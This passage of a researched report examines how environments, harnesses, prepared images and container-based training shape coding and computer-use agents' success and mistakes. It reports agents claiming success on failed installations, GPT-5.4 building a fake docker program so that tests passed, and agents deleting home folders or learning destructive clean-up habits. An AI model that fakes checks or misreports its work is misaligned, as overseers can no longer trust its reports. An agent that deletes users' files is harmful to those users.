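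Liu and colleagues also tested the three models on 86 tasks using 50 older versions of real servers. The models scored between 4.1% and 12.3% lower on the old versions than on the current ones. The drop was similar in size to the one in the main experiment, but here the older tools gave the lower scores. A likely reason is that the tasks suited the current tools. If so, the harm comes from a mismatch between task and tools, and updates are only one cause of it.

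Operators could prevent this loss by keeping the tools they control at a fixed version, but they often can't do this with services that other people run. Of the remote servers that Liu and colleagues monitored, 72.7% worked in the first week and 52.0% in the twelfth.

### Windows, Linux and the missing Mac

Operating systems are hard to compare because few tasks and few harnesses work unchanged on more than one. Li, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to a like-for-like comparison in *RepoLaunch*. They collected programming tasks from public projects on Linux and on Windows, and wrote a Windows harness with the same tools as SWE-agent, a common Linux harness.

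| Model | Linux, with SWE-agent | Windows, with Win-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.8% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 22.7% | 20.0% |

Five of the six models did worse on Windows than on Linux. But the Windows set has only 65 tasks, so each score on it has a margin of error of about 11 points, and its tasks differ from the Linux ones.

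The types of failure are more informative than the scores. Agents failed to run the project or reproduce the reported bug more often on Windows than on Linux. They wrote wrong fixes less often, because many of the Windows fixes were simple, such as converting a file path from the Unix format. The agents evidently had more trouble with the Windows environment than with the code. The gap between the two systems might have been wider if the Windows tasks had been as hard to program as the Linux tasks.

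*OS-Bench* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents projects from which the code for one operating system had been removed. The agents had to restore support for that system without breaking the project on the other. Even the best results were low, with 26.4% of tasks solved for restoring Linux support and 20.4% for restoring Windows support. The six-point difference does not measure the effect of the operating system, because the two groups contain different tasks and the three Linux harnesses do not run in Windows containers.

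Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) attributes part of the Windows problem to training. Models have seen far more bash than PowerShell, so they write bash more fluently and recover better from its errors. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer asking an agent to deploy new code to a live service. The agent joins two commands with `&&`, which works in bash but not in the developer's version of PowerShell. After the error message, it sends the commands separately. The mistake took one exchange to fix and did no damage.

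Macs are largely missing from these comparisons, even though at least two of the home-folder deletions described earlier happened on them. *RepoLaunch* could not include Macs because no public macOS image with a command line was available, which it attributes mainly to Apple's policy.

### Changed screens and unfamiliar apps

Some agents operate a phone or desktop the way a person does, by looking at the screen and tapping, clicking or typing, so their environment includes every font, theme and menu. For *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list, and made the apps' appearance and contents adjustable. They gave seven agents 15 easy tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, and ran more than 10,000 trials.

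Success rates were fairly stable within one version of the apps, but for many agents they varied by more than 50% between versions. In the most extreme case, the average success rate of Kimi-VL-3B, a small model, ranged from 63% to 4%. The eight variations included ordinary ones, such as a dark theme or German text, but also misleading descriptions and text written to disrupt the agent. The full range therefore overstates how much a typical user's settings would affect the success rate. The test predates the current generation of models.

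*AndroidReality* (2026) tested phone agents under more ordinary changes, and every agent still lost between 13 and 36 points. Larger text, a different theme and a rotated screen lowered scores most consistently, because these settings move or restyle the buttons and agents kept tapping where they had learned to expect them. Disturbances to the agent's own actions did less harm, since most agents tried again.

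*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) replaced the app instead of its settings, for example by asking agents to send the same text message in a different messaging app. The average success rate of 11 agents fell from 38.7% to 27.3%, which is an environment robustness of about 0.71. The confidence interval for the drop is 9.1 to 14.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Agents did better in the original app on 39 of the 50 task types examined more closely, and better in the new apps on 10. Some of the new apps may be harder to use, so the drop can't all be attributed to unfamiliarity.

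The size of the drop also depends on the agent. *RealGUINoise* (2026) changed the appearance of screens and measured how much of its original success each agent lost. Claude Computer Use lost 6.6%, while Browser-Use lost 41.4%, even though it reads the underlying structure of a web page as well as a screenshot. The two products use different models and harnesses, so the comparison does not show why their losses differed.

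Real desktops also change while the agent is working. In OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks, nothing else normally happens on the computer. *ENVS* (2026) adds a simulated second user who takes notes or browses folders, along with notifications, pop-up windows and windows that get pushed aside. Its 153 kinds of disturbance can delay or distract the agent but can't make a task impossible. Tests like this need many repetitions because agents that complete an OSWorld task once may fail it the next time under the same conditions, as Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues found in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026).

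### When the test equipment causes the difference

An agent can also perform better on a developer's machine than its test score suggests, because the machine may have tools that the test container lacks. Editors usually run a language server, a program that checks code and reports errors as someone writes it. Microsoft observed agents correcting their code in response to these reports before finishing a step. If a test container has no language server, the agent doesn't find the same error until it builds the program, and by then it may have written more code that depends on the error.

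Incidental details, such as account and folder names, can also affect what an agent does. Microsoft tested which cloud provider agents would choose when the user expressed no preference. The test account was called `azureuser`, so the name of Microsoft's cloud service appeared in every file path. The agent chose Azure, and the testers could not tell whether it would have done so anyway. They also saw agents leave out login checks and simplify error handling in folders with names like `poc`, short for "proof of concept". When they gave four models the same requests on Windows and Linux, several used .NET on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. Microsoft reported these observations from its own tests without rates or error margins, but others can easily check them.

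When tasks have time limits, a slow computer can make an agent appear to fail. To prevent this in version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, its maintainers ran the tasks with generous time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that no longer affected the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Scores from before and after such a change are not comparable, so the maintainers require new runs whenever the agent's resources change.

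Broken containers and graders cause similar errors. While checking AOS-Bench, its developers found and excluded ten tasks that had been scored zero even though the grader never ran. Suppose an agent solves 80% of the tasks in both environments, but 5% of its runs in only one of them get false zeros like these. Its measured success rate there would fall to 76%, giving an environment robustness of 0.95 with no change in its behaviour.

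Leaving out the affected tasks can also bias a score. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 70% of those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how it did on the missing 23. That range is wider than some of the differences between environments that researchers want to measure.

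### What a comparison of harmful mistakes would need

None of these studies compares how often agents make harmful mistakes in standard images and on real machines. No published comparison has turned up, although one may exist. Success rates are a poor substitute, because an agent can fail a task harmlessly or complete it and still destroy something.

Some of the results hint that changing the environment could lead an agent to cause harm. In *StressWeb* (2026), the share of runs in which a web agent repeated exactly the same action rose from 58.4% on normal websites to 96.6% in the worst of six altered settings. Such repetition could do harm if the agent were submitting a payment rather than clicking a dead button. The extra planning errors in *MCPEvol-Bench* could also lead to harm if the agent had permission to delete things. Neither study measured whether any harm occurred.

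Rabanser and colleagues came closer because they did score harm. They used a language model to check the tau-bench runs for violations such as unauthorized changes to a booking or access to an account without an identity check. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. However, the published results do not separate violations in the original environment from those in the altered one. The study would also be too small to compare rare accidents. With 26 tasks and five runs each, a model completes 130 runs per condition. If it made a harmful mistake in 10 out of every 10,000 runs, the expected number of harmful mistakes per condition would be 0.13.

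*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends a power analysis, which works out the number of runs before the experiment starts. Suppose agents make 10 harmful mistakes per 10,000 runs on real machines and 5 per 10,000 in a standard image. The usual approximation for the number of runs needed in each environment is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.001 and *p*₂ is 0.0005. The value 1.96 sets the significance level, the risk of reporting a difference when there is none, at 5%. The value 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. The result is about 47,000 runs per environment, or 94,000 in total. From these runs, the researchers should expect only about 47 harmful mistakes in one group and 23 or 24 in the other.

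| Rate in the first environment | Rate in the second | Runs needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per 10,000 | 8 per 10,000 | about 350,000 |
| 10 per 10,000 | 5 per 10,000 | about 47,000 |
| 100 per 10,000 | 50 per 10,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1,000 per 10,000 | 500 per 10,000 | about 430 |

An experiment with 94,000 runs is expensive but possible for a large AI company. At 89 minutes per run, the average for the long terminal tasks mentioned earlier, it would take about 16 years on one machine, or six days on 1,000 machines in parallel.

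The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not, because an ambiguous clean-up request may cause trouble repeatedly while most tasks never do. With 470 tasks and 100 runs of each, a correlation of only 0.01 between runs of the same task would nearly double the number of runs required. Using the same tasks in both environments would recover some of the lost precision.

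The experiment would also need files that an agent could damage, which a fresh image lacks. Researchers could copy real computers, replace private files and credentials with realistic substitutes, and have agents run the same tasks on the copies and in a standard image holding equivalent files. Comparing each disk before and after the run would show unrequested deletions and changes, and records of network traffic would indicate whether the agent had sent data elsewhere or used a credential it had not been given.

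The study would need far fewer runs if it used risky tasks. Clean-ups, migrations and repairs of broken backups give an agent more chances to destroy something than writing a small function does. If these tasks raised the rate to 100 harmful mistakes per 10,000 runs, about 4,700 runs per environment would be enough to detect a halving. The study could show whether the environment matters for risky work, but its failure rates would not apply to everyday use, where most tasks are less risky.

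## What is gained and lost by running every agent in the same prepared image?

An operator can avoid many of the differences between machines by giving every agent a copy of one image in which the software already works. The agents then skip installation, where good models still often fail. In one 2026 test, GPT-5.4 failed to get ordinary software projects running in more than a quarter of its attempts. But images go out of date, some jobs don't fit in them, and a flaw in an image affects every agent that uses it.

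### From a recipe to identical copies

Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* explains how Cursor, the coding tool in the PocketOS incident, prepares machines for agents that run in the cloud instead of on the user's computer:

1. The user, or an agent working for the user, writes a Dockerfile. This is a recipe of commands that install system software on top of a basic Ubuntu image.
2. A second file names an install script. For a JavaScript project, the script might run `pnpm install`, which downloads the packages the project needs.
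3. Cursor builds the image from the recipe, copies the project's code into it and runs the install script.
4. If the script succeeds, Cursor saves the contents of the disk as a "Build", which becomes the active one.
5. Each new agent starts from the active Build. Cursor then runs any startup commands, for example to start a database.

As with the SWE-bench images, the recipe alone does not guarantee identical machines. One of Cursor's examples installs Docker 28.5.2 but doesn't specify a version of containerd, a supporting program. Agents that start from the same Build get the same files because they use the same saved disk.

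### What happens when agents do the installation

Several benchmarks measure how much work a prepared image saves. They give an agent a project on a nearly empty machine and ask it to get the software running. *EnvBench* left out projects that a simple script could install. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 54 tasks from the SetupBench benchmark that cover seven groups of programming languages and tools. Its agent installs software in stages and saves a snapshot after each one, so it can go back if an early choice turns out to be wrong.

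Shi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Forking*, tested a system that tries several installations in parallel and keeps the first one its agent considers complete. Their benchmark, Multi-Docker-Eval, is stricter than most because the environment must reproduce a reported bug, with the project's tests failing before the developers' fix and passing after it. *EnvAgent* (2026) applied a looser standard to 54 projects, counting every image that could be built and run as a success. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *DeployBench*, asked agents to install the software behind 51 published research projects and then reran a small version of an experiment from each paper.

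| Benchmark | Best result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *EnvBench*, 329 Python projects (2025) | Best of three approaches, with GPT-4o models | 6.7% |
| *EnvBench*, 665 projects in Java and Kotlin (2025) | Best of three approaches, with GPT-4o models | 29.5% |
| SetupBench, 54 projects | HerAgent with GPT-5.4 | 72.8% per attempt |
| Multi-Docker-Eval, 334 tasks | SpecBuild, the system of Shi and colleagues, with GPT-5.5 | 58.4% |
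| *EnvAgent*, 54 projects | EnvAgent | 90.7% |
| *DeployBench*, 51 research projects | OpenHands with GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% |

These rates can't be compared directly because the projects and the definitions of success differ. They show that installation was still unreliable in 2026, even for systems designed to do it. The newest model named in these results is GPT-5.5, so later models may do better.

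Li and colleagues report a higher figure for SetupBench, 90.7%, which counts a project as a success if any of three attempts worked. An agent that has to install everything at the start of each task succeeds roughly 72.8% of the time, and the tested agent succeeded in all three attempts on only 25 of the 54 projects. Someone preparing an image needs only one success, which every later agent can reuse, so they can expect a rate closer to 90.7% if they can tell which attempt worked.

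A prepared image also saves time. An attempt to install a project with GPT-5.4 took 21 minutes on average and cost about $0.30. At that rate, 1,000 agents each installing the same project would spend about 350 hours in total.

Li and colleagues sorted 904 records of failed installations, from all their experiments, by cause. Missing packages or other components accounted for 45.6%, and conflicts between packages for 17.5%. Errors in the scripts the agent wrote caused another 12.5%, as did running the wrong tests or running tests incorrectly. The rest were mostly missing system software and unsuitable versions of a language or build tool.

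Many of these errors are hard to trace because they only show up several steps later. In one attempt to install DataHub, a data catalogue, the agent's seventh command successfully installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. But Node 17 comes with a new version of the encryption library OpenSSL that lacks an old function DataHub's web interface needs, and the agent only got an error at the fourteenth command. Repeating or repairing that command would not have helped, because the mistake was in the seventh.

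On a real machine, such repairs could also do harm. Only 38.3% of the successful SetupBench runs needed no repair. In the rest, the agent changed something after an error, and on a user's laptop it might have replaced a version of Node that another project relied on. Imbue's *Keystone-Eval* (2026) describes agents that, in badly prepared projects, write code without testing it or install packages in dangerous ways. An agent in a working image has less reason to do either. None of these studies counted how often an installation damaged something, so the reduction in harm is plausible but unmeasured.

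### Installations that only seem to work

If an agent prepares the image, somebody has to check the result, because agents often report success when they have failed. In *DeployBench*, the agents decided they were finished in 102 of the 181 failed runs, and reported success in 60 of those. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex installed the library from a paper on fine-tuning language models and tested it on a toy model. The test worked, but the paper's experiment needed another package that the agent had not installed. Shi and colleagues' system, using GPT-5.5, submitted an environment for about 250 of the 334 tasks, and about 55 of those failed the benchmark's check.

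Imbue, an AI company, designed its evaluation to detect this problem. Agents prepared an image and a single test command for each of nearly 200 projects, with a budget of $10 and 60 minutes per project. Imbue first checked that the image could be built and that the test command reported success. It then introduced up to 20 faults into the project's code, one at a time, and reran the tests after each one. If the tests still passed, either they did not cover the faulty code or the agent had set them up incorrectly. To pass this second check, a set-up had to detect as many faults as the best model's set-up did, and its tests had to pass again once Imbue restored the code.

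Claude Opus 4.6 completed 93% of the projects but passed the second check on only 58%. GPT-5.4 completed fewer, 85%, but passed the second check on 75%. For example, on numpy, a mathematics library for Python, Claude's test command kept using the compiled code already in the image, so 48,968 tests passed even though the source code now contained a fault. GPT-5.4's command recompiled changed code and detected all 20 faults.

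GPT-5.4 did not always produce the more trustworthy set-up. Three tests in another project checked whether Python code could run inside a Docker container, which was impossible in Imbue's sandbox. GPT-5.4 created a fake `docker` program that ran the Python code directly, so the tests passed without using Docker. Claude skipped the tests and left a comment explaining why. Yet GPT-5.4's set-up detected 11 of the 20 faults in that project, while Claude's detected none.

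A prepared image therefore moves the risk of a bad installation from every task to one build, which a person has time to inspect. But if a company adopted Claude's numpy image without inspecting it, every agent working in it could break the compiled code, see all its tests pass and report the job as done.

### Code that only runs where the agent wrote it

An agent can also write code that depends on software it never listed. Suppose a developer installed OpenSSL for an earlier project, and an agent on the same laptop writes a C++ program that uses it. The program compiles there, but the project's files don't list OpenSSL as a dependency, so a colleague without it gets an error. tianpan.co's *The Coding Agent That Passes Locally and Fails in CI*, an essay without data, lists other things an agent may use on a laptop without noticing, including a saved login for a private package store and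 a database that is already running.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues changed their agent so that it still repaired problems in the running container but no longer added the repairs to its installation script. Of the 54 projects, 36 passed the agent's checks in the running container, but only 20 passed when the researchers ran the scripts in a clean container. With the original agent, which recorded its repairs, 52 projects passed in both containers.

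Two other studies had agents write whole projects, then tried to run them in a clean environment. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025) collected 300 projects from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, and 205 of them (68.3%) ran without changes. Of the 95 that failed, only 10 did so because of missing packages, while 50 had ordinary bugs in the code, which a prepared image would not have fixed.

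Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, gave newer versions of the three agents 50 tasks in each of four programming languages, making 600 projects. They told the agents that the code had to run on a clean Ubuntu machine with only the language's basic tools. The share of projects that ran on the first attempt ranged from 18% for Claude Code's Java projects to 96% for its JavaScript projects. After the agents received the error messages and had up to ten chances to make corrections, at least 94% of the projects ran for every combination of agent and language.

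Undeclared software played a much larger part in the failures of Claude Code's C++ projects. Of 50 projects, 32 failed at the first attempt, and in 28 of these the code expected a system library, such as OpenSSL, that was not on the machine. Claude repaired all 28 after seeing the error. Codex made the same assumption in 5 of its 28 failures, and Gemini in none of its 10.

Vangala and Malik conclude that the clean image reveals a mismatch between the environment the agent assumed and the one it was writing for. The differences between the three agents support this, because all of them had the same container and instructions. In the laptop example, too, the project lacks an installation instruction whether or not anyone tries it elsewhere, and the developer's old copy of OpenSSL hides the omission. A very bare image can make such omissions seem to matter more often than they do, since many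 real computers have OpenSSL, but these agents knew that the target machine would be bare.

A well-stocked image can hide undeclared dependencies. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists the software preinstalled on Claude Code's cloud machines, including compilers for several languages and the databases PostgreSQL and Redis. Code that an agent writes there may depend on any of these without declaring it. The project then works for every agent using that image but fails for a customer who doesn't have the undeclared software. Developers need to run the finished code in a second, barer image to catch such errors.

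A shared image prevents agents from choosing different software for the same job. Vangala and Malik ran Claude Code three times on each task and compared the packages it listed. In 183 comparisons, the three lists never matched. Across the three runs, it typically named five or six packages, and almost none appeared in all three lists. Agents that each prepare their own environment would therefore start with different software, even before any configuration drift.

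### Ageing

An image stays the same while newer versions of its software are released. After a few months it may lack security fixes or the newer packages a project needs. Rebuilding the image solves this but can introduce new faults, because any program without an exact version specified may have changed. Specifying exact versions for every program avoids unexpected changes, but then somebody has to decide when to update each one.

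Anthropic's service rebuilds its saved environments about every seven days, or sooner if the user changes the set-up script or the list of permitted websites. In Cursor's service, a failed rebuild does not replace the working Build, so agents can carry on, but if nobody investigates the failure, they will keep using an increasingly old image. If a branch of the project needs different packages, the agent can run the install script again, though this brings back some of the installation work that the image was meant to remove. Rebuilding also does not address changes in outside services, which lowered agents' scores in *MCPEvol-Bench*.

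Prepared images can also be useful for keeping old software. *DeployBench* includes ten projects from 2011 to 2018, and GPT-5.3-Codex got four of them working, compared with 22 of the 41 newer ones. One of the old projects, a data storage system called SILT, used functions that later versions of its libraries had removed. GPT-5.3-Codex had to write a 52-line file to replace some of them and change eight other files. If SILT's developers had saved a complete image in 2011, an agent could have run the program with its old libraries and without this work, but the image would also have had years of known security holes.

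### Jobs that do not fit

Some software needs hardware or a kernel that a container image cannot supply. Of the 51 projects in *DeployBench*, 22 require a graphics processor and five require a specially modified Linux kernel, which an ordinary container cannot start. The five models succeeded on these kernel projects only 24% of the time on average, so installation is hardest for some of the projects that containers suit least. The benchmark did not allow Docker, so this result does not show how the models would have done with prepared images. A prepared virtual machine could include a modified kernel, and a cloud provider could offer machines with graphics processors, so the obstacle is often what a service offers.

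Anthropic's cloud machines have about four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk space. Users can add software to the base image but cannot replace it. For larger jobs, Anthropic recommends running Claude Code on the user's own hardware. The heaviest jobs may therefore run on users' own machines, where a mistake can do the most damage.

Live data and logins cause similar trouble. Anthropic's service has no dedicated store for passwords and keys, and an agent there can't log in to services that require a browser. Cursor lets users supply credentials, which makes more jobs possible but gives the agent access to things outside the image. Loading a copy of a database into the image works for testing a program, but an agent that has to correct yesterday's invoices needs the live database.

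A uniform image also leaves out personal settings. Claude Code reads instructions from a file in the user's home folder, but the cloud machine doesn't have that file. A user who had written "never delete anything without asking" in that file would lose the instruction when moving to the cloud, unless they added it to the project's files.

### One flaw and a thousand agents

When many agents use one image, they may all fail together. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of failing. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, whether or not the failures have a common cause. But if they do, the actual number is more likely to be far from 10.

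If each agent fails or succeeds independently of the others, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

The company can then expect between 4 and 16 failures on most days, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%. Now suppose that the whole risk comes from a flaw in the shared image. There is a 99% chance that no agent fails and a 1% chance that the flaw appears and stops all 1,000. The standard deviation of the number of failures rises to about 99.5.

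Real cases probably fall in between. The middle column of the table assumes a 0.5% chance that a shared flaw stops every agent. Otherwise, each agent has about a 0.5% chance of failing on its own.

| | Independent failures | About half the risk shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 70 | 99.5 |
| Chance that no agent fails | 0.004% | 0.6% | 99% |
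| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 0.5% | 1% |

If each failure requires a $50 rerun, the average loss is $500 in all three columns, and a company that can afford an occasional $50,000 loss has little reason to prefer one. The choice matters more when failures are harder to handle in large numbers. A team that can repair 20 agents a day would almost always fix ten independent failures the same day, but would need 50 days to repair 1,000 agents one at a time.

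Computers that run the same software can all fail from the same fault, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file for its Falcon software, which made Windows computers crash. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start properly to download the correction, so staff had to delete the file by hand on each machine. Macs and Linux computers did not crash, because the faulty file was only for Windows.

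An attacker who gets a malicious package into a widely used image reaches every agent that starts from it. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Daniel Geer and six co-authors warned of a similar risk from Microsoft's dominance, which they argued had created a monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. Their main concern was that attackers could use one weakness against most of the world's computers, and they recommended a greater variety of software.

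The usual reply is that a company with 1,000 different machines has to find and fix problems on each of them, while a company with one image can inspect it thoroughly and repair it once. This reply is stronger for agents than it was for the computers in the CrowdStrike outage, because agents' environments are disposable. The operator can correct the image, or go back to an earlier one, and start 1,000 new copies. Cursor, for example, lets users select an older successful Build. Repairs in the example would then take only as long as finding the flaw and restarting the agents, instead of 50 days. But as with any restored snapshot, this does not undo what the agents have already sent, such as 1,000 wrong invoices.

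Inspection can also miss flaws. CrowdStrike's program for checking configuration files had a bug that let the faulty file through. The company later promised to release such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines. Operators can do the same with a new image. A trial with ten agents will reveal a flaw that stops every agent. But if a flaw affects only one task in 100, ten trial tasks have less than a 10% chance of including an affected one, and a 95% chance takes about 300. Rare flaws are therefore likely to get past a small trial, though they also stop fewer agents.

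Agents on different machines can still fail in the same way if they use the same model and harness. The users who lost their home folders to GPT-5.6 Sol had separate computers, but OpenAI traced the deletions to the same mistake with the HOME variable. A company that wants to avoid simultaneous failures would have to vary the model as well as the image, and test each combination.

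## Do agents make fewer mistakes in environments like those they were trained in?

An agent is probably more likely to finish its task in an environment like those it was trained in, although the measured advantage is often small, and it is less clear that a familiar environment prevents damage. Developers train coding agents largely in containers that hold nothing of value, which may reward habits that are harmless there but destructive on a real machine. OpenAI has tried to correct one such habit by adding a simulated user whose work the agent must leave alone.

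### How agents train in containers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a good score. A typical round of training for a coding agent goes like this:

1. The training software starts several containers from one image, each with the same project and the same task, such as fixing a bug.
2. An agent works in each container until it submits a solution or runs out of steps.
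3. The software runs the project's tests and gives each attempt a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.
4. It compares the rewards and adjusts the model so that commands from the better attempts become more likely.
5. It discards the containers.

Some developers do this on a large scale. The KwaiKAT team, which makes the coding model KAT-Coder, built more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages, according to its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). Agents that operate a screen can learn in a similar way. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained both kinds of agent inside the harnesses that people use, on a few hundred to a few thousand tasks.

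Step 4 often relies on a simple formula, which Le, Cheng and colleagues used in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026):

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

Here *r* is the reward for one attempt, *μ* is the average reward in its group, *σ* is the standard deviation, and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. The result, *A*, is the attempt's advantage. If *A* is positive, training makes everything the agent did in that attempt more likely, including steps that had nothing to do with the success.

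Suppose an agent tries eight times to fix a bug. In four attempts it first deletes every file that git does not track, to get a clean start, and in the other four it leaves those files alone. If two attempts of each kind pass, the mean reward *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages of the deleting attempts add up to zero, and training neither encourages nor discourages deletion. But if the clean start helps, so that three of the deleting attempts pass and only one of the others does, the advantages total +2 for the deleting attempts and −2 for the others, and training favours deletion even though nobody intended it to.

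### What a disposable container may teach

In the invented example, the agent has learned something that is sensible in a container, where untracked files are usually leftovers, but dangerous on a laptop.

An agent trained in containers can also learn to expect administrator rights. Unless the image specifies another user, programs in a Docker container run as root, the account that can change anything on the system, so the agent can overwrite a system file without entering a password. The same command would fail harmlessly on most laptops, but it would overwrite the file on a server where the owner also works as root.

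Agents may also learn to treat every file as their own. An agent that trains alone has made every change in the project since the run began, so `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes, can destroy only its own work. If a user is editing the same project, the command destroys the user's uncommitted edits too.

Developers also tidy the containers to make training more useful. The KwaiKAT team removes each project's git history so that the agent cannot find the reference solution there, and installs many updates in advance to let it concentrate on the code. These are good choices for teaching programming, but they give the agent little practice with a project whose history is worth protecting. Besides using test results, the team removes or gives less weight to successful attempts that tampered with tests or took other shortcuts, and checks whether the agent kept its changes small.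 These checks could discourage some careless behaviour, depending on whether they cover more than the project's code.

No developer appears to have confirmed that training in containers caused any of the incidents described earlier. Such training could explain why GPT-5.6 Sol deleted home folders, since deleting one in a throwaway container does no lasting harm, but this is only an inference. OpenAI called the deletions "an honest mistake", according to The Decoder.

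### Match the training, or vary it?

One of two opposing ideas about how to reduce agents' mistakes is to run them in the environments they were trained in. Learning theory supports this in general terms, because the guaranteed upper limit on a model's error rises as conditions diverge from those in training. An operator following this advice would copy the system image used in training as closely as possible.

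The other idea is to vary the training environments, because a model that sees only one may learn shortcuts that fail elsewhere. This idea is older than language-model agents. In robotics, domain randomization means training a robot in simulations that randomly vary properties such as colour, lighting and friction, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. Researchers have also used games that generate new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few.

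The KwaiKAT team applies the second idea to coding agents. It warns that training only in "a fixed harness and clean sandbox" can make a model depend on that interface and recover badly from realistic failures. The team therefore randomly varies the tools' names, their input and output formats, and the wording of the prompts, without changing what the tools do. It also introduces missing packages, temporary command failures, cut-off output and noisy logs. KAT-Coder-V2.5 came second among the models the team tested on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, but that ranking does not show how much the random changes contributed.

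### Evidence for familiar surroundings

Most of the direct evidence is about the harness, which researchers can change more easily than the whole machine. Trained models reach high success rates in ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent plans household tasks. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes these rates largely to training with one harness chosen in advance.

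Tuning a model for one harness can also fail to improve its programming more generally. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested models that their developers had tuned for the SWE-agent harness by having them write a missing piece of code in Django, a Python framework for websites. The tuned models beat the original inside the harness, but the larger tuned model, with 32 billion parameters, did no better than the original outside it.

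But the tuned models did not always score higher in the familiar harness. The smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, scored 24.5 in the harness and 5.9 without it. The larger one scored 66.6 without the harness. In the harness, it scored 39.6 with a limit of ten steps and 63.5 with a limit of 75. The agent had to find and open the relevant file itself in the harness, and ten steps were evidently too few, so the step limit affected the larger model's score more than familiarity did.

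Some mistakes seem to come from the harness itself, and training a model in that harness might not remove them. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each harness had its own typical pattern of failures, which appeared with both models. Success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and only the largest difference was too big to put down to chance. Token use per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40 (tokens are the units of text a model processes).

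Le and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it on 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 tasks in four harnesses, including OpenHands and Aider, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified. Averaged over six versions of the model, the success rate was 9.27% in OpenHands and 2.14% in Aider, a gap of about seven points. The best and worst versions differed by only 0.91 points. The harness also had more influence than training on how often the agent searched, edited and tested. For this model, choosing a good harness would have helped far more than training the model in the harness it would use.

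### Evidence for varied training

The gains from more varied training can be large. *Agent-World* (2026) trained models on between 0 and about 2,000 artificial environments with different tools. The average score on four sets of test tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. About half of that gain came from web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. The biggest improvements came between 10 and 500 environments, and adding more after that helped less.

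More practice in one environment is a poor substitute for training in a variety of them. *RLVE* (2025) used programs as environments, which generated reasoning problems and checked the answers. Training on more kinds of problem consistently improved results on 50 kinds that the models had not seen. A single program can generate unlimited problems, but training on those alone did not produce the same improvement.

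*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model did better on mathematics, which was not part of the training, after training on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds than after training on 25,000 real problems from programming contests. The two sets of problems differed in source as well as variety, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

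Several experiments found that skills learned in one setting carry over to others:

- In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), agents learned to search for answers in one fictional world. They did about as well in a new world of the same size and in one ten times larger, so they had not simply memorized facts.
- *DCAS* (2026) trained a model on recordings of planned work in one harness. The benefit carried over to a newer version of that harness and to others that the model had never used.
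- The gains in *OpenForgeRL* also transferred to unseen harnesses. After training, the agents checked their own actions more and completed more of their plans, which could plausibly prevent some accidents as well.

Le and colleagues provide the main counterexample. Their two training methods raised the success rate by an estimated 0.48 and 0.77 points in the four training harnesses. In a fifth harness not used in training, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, and either could be due to chance.

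The two methods differed in how they grouped attempts for the advantage formula. Suppose all attempts at a task in one harness succeed and all those in another fail. If the software compares attempts only within each harness, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If it pools attempts from both harnesses, the model learns to imitate the successful ones, including habits that work only in the first harness. Neither method was reliably better in the unseen harness. The model solved so few tasks that this result may not apply to stronger models.

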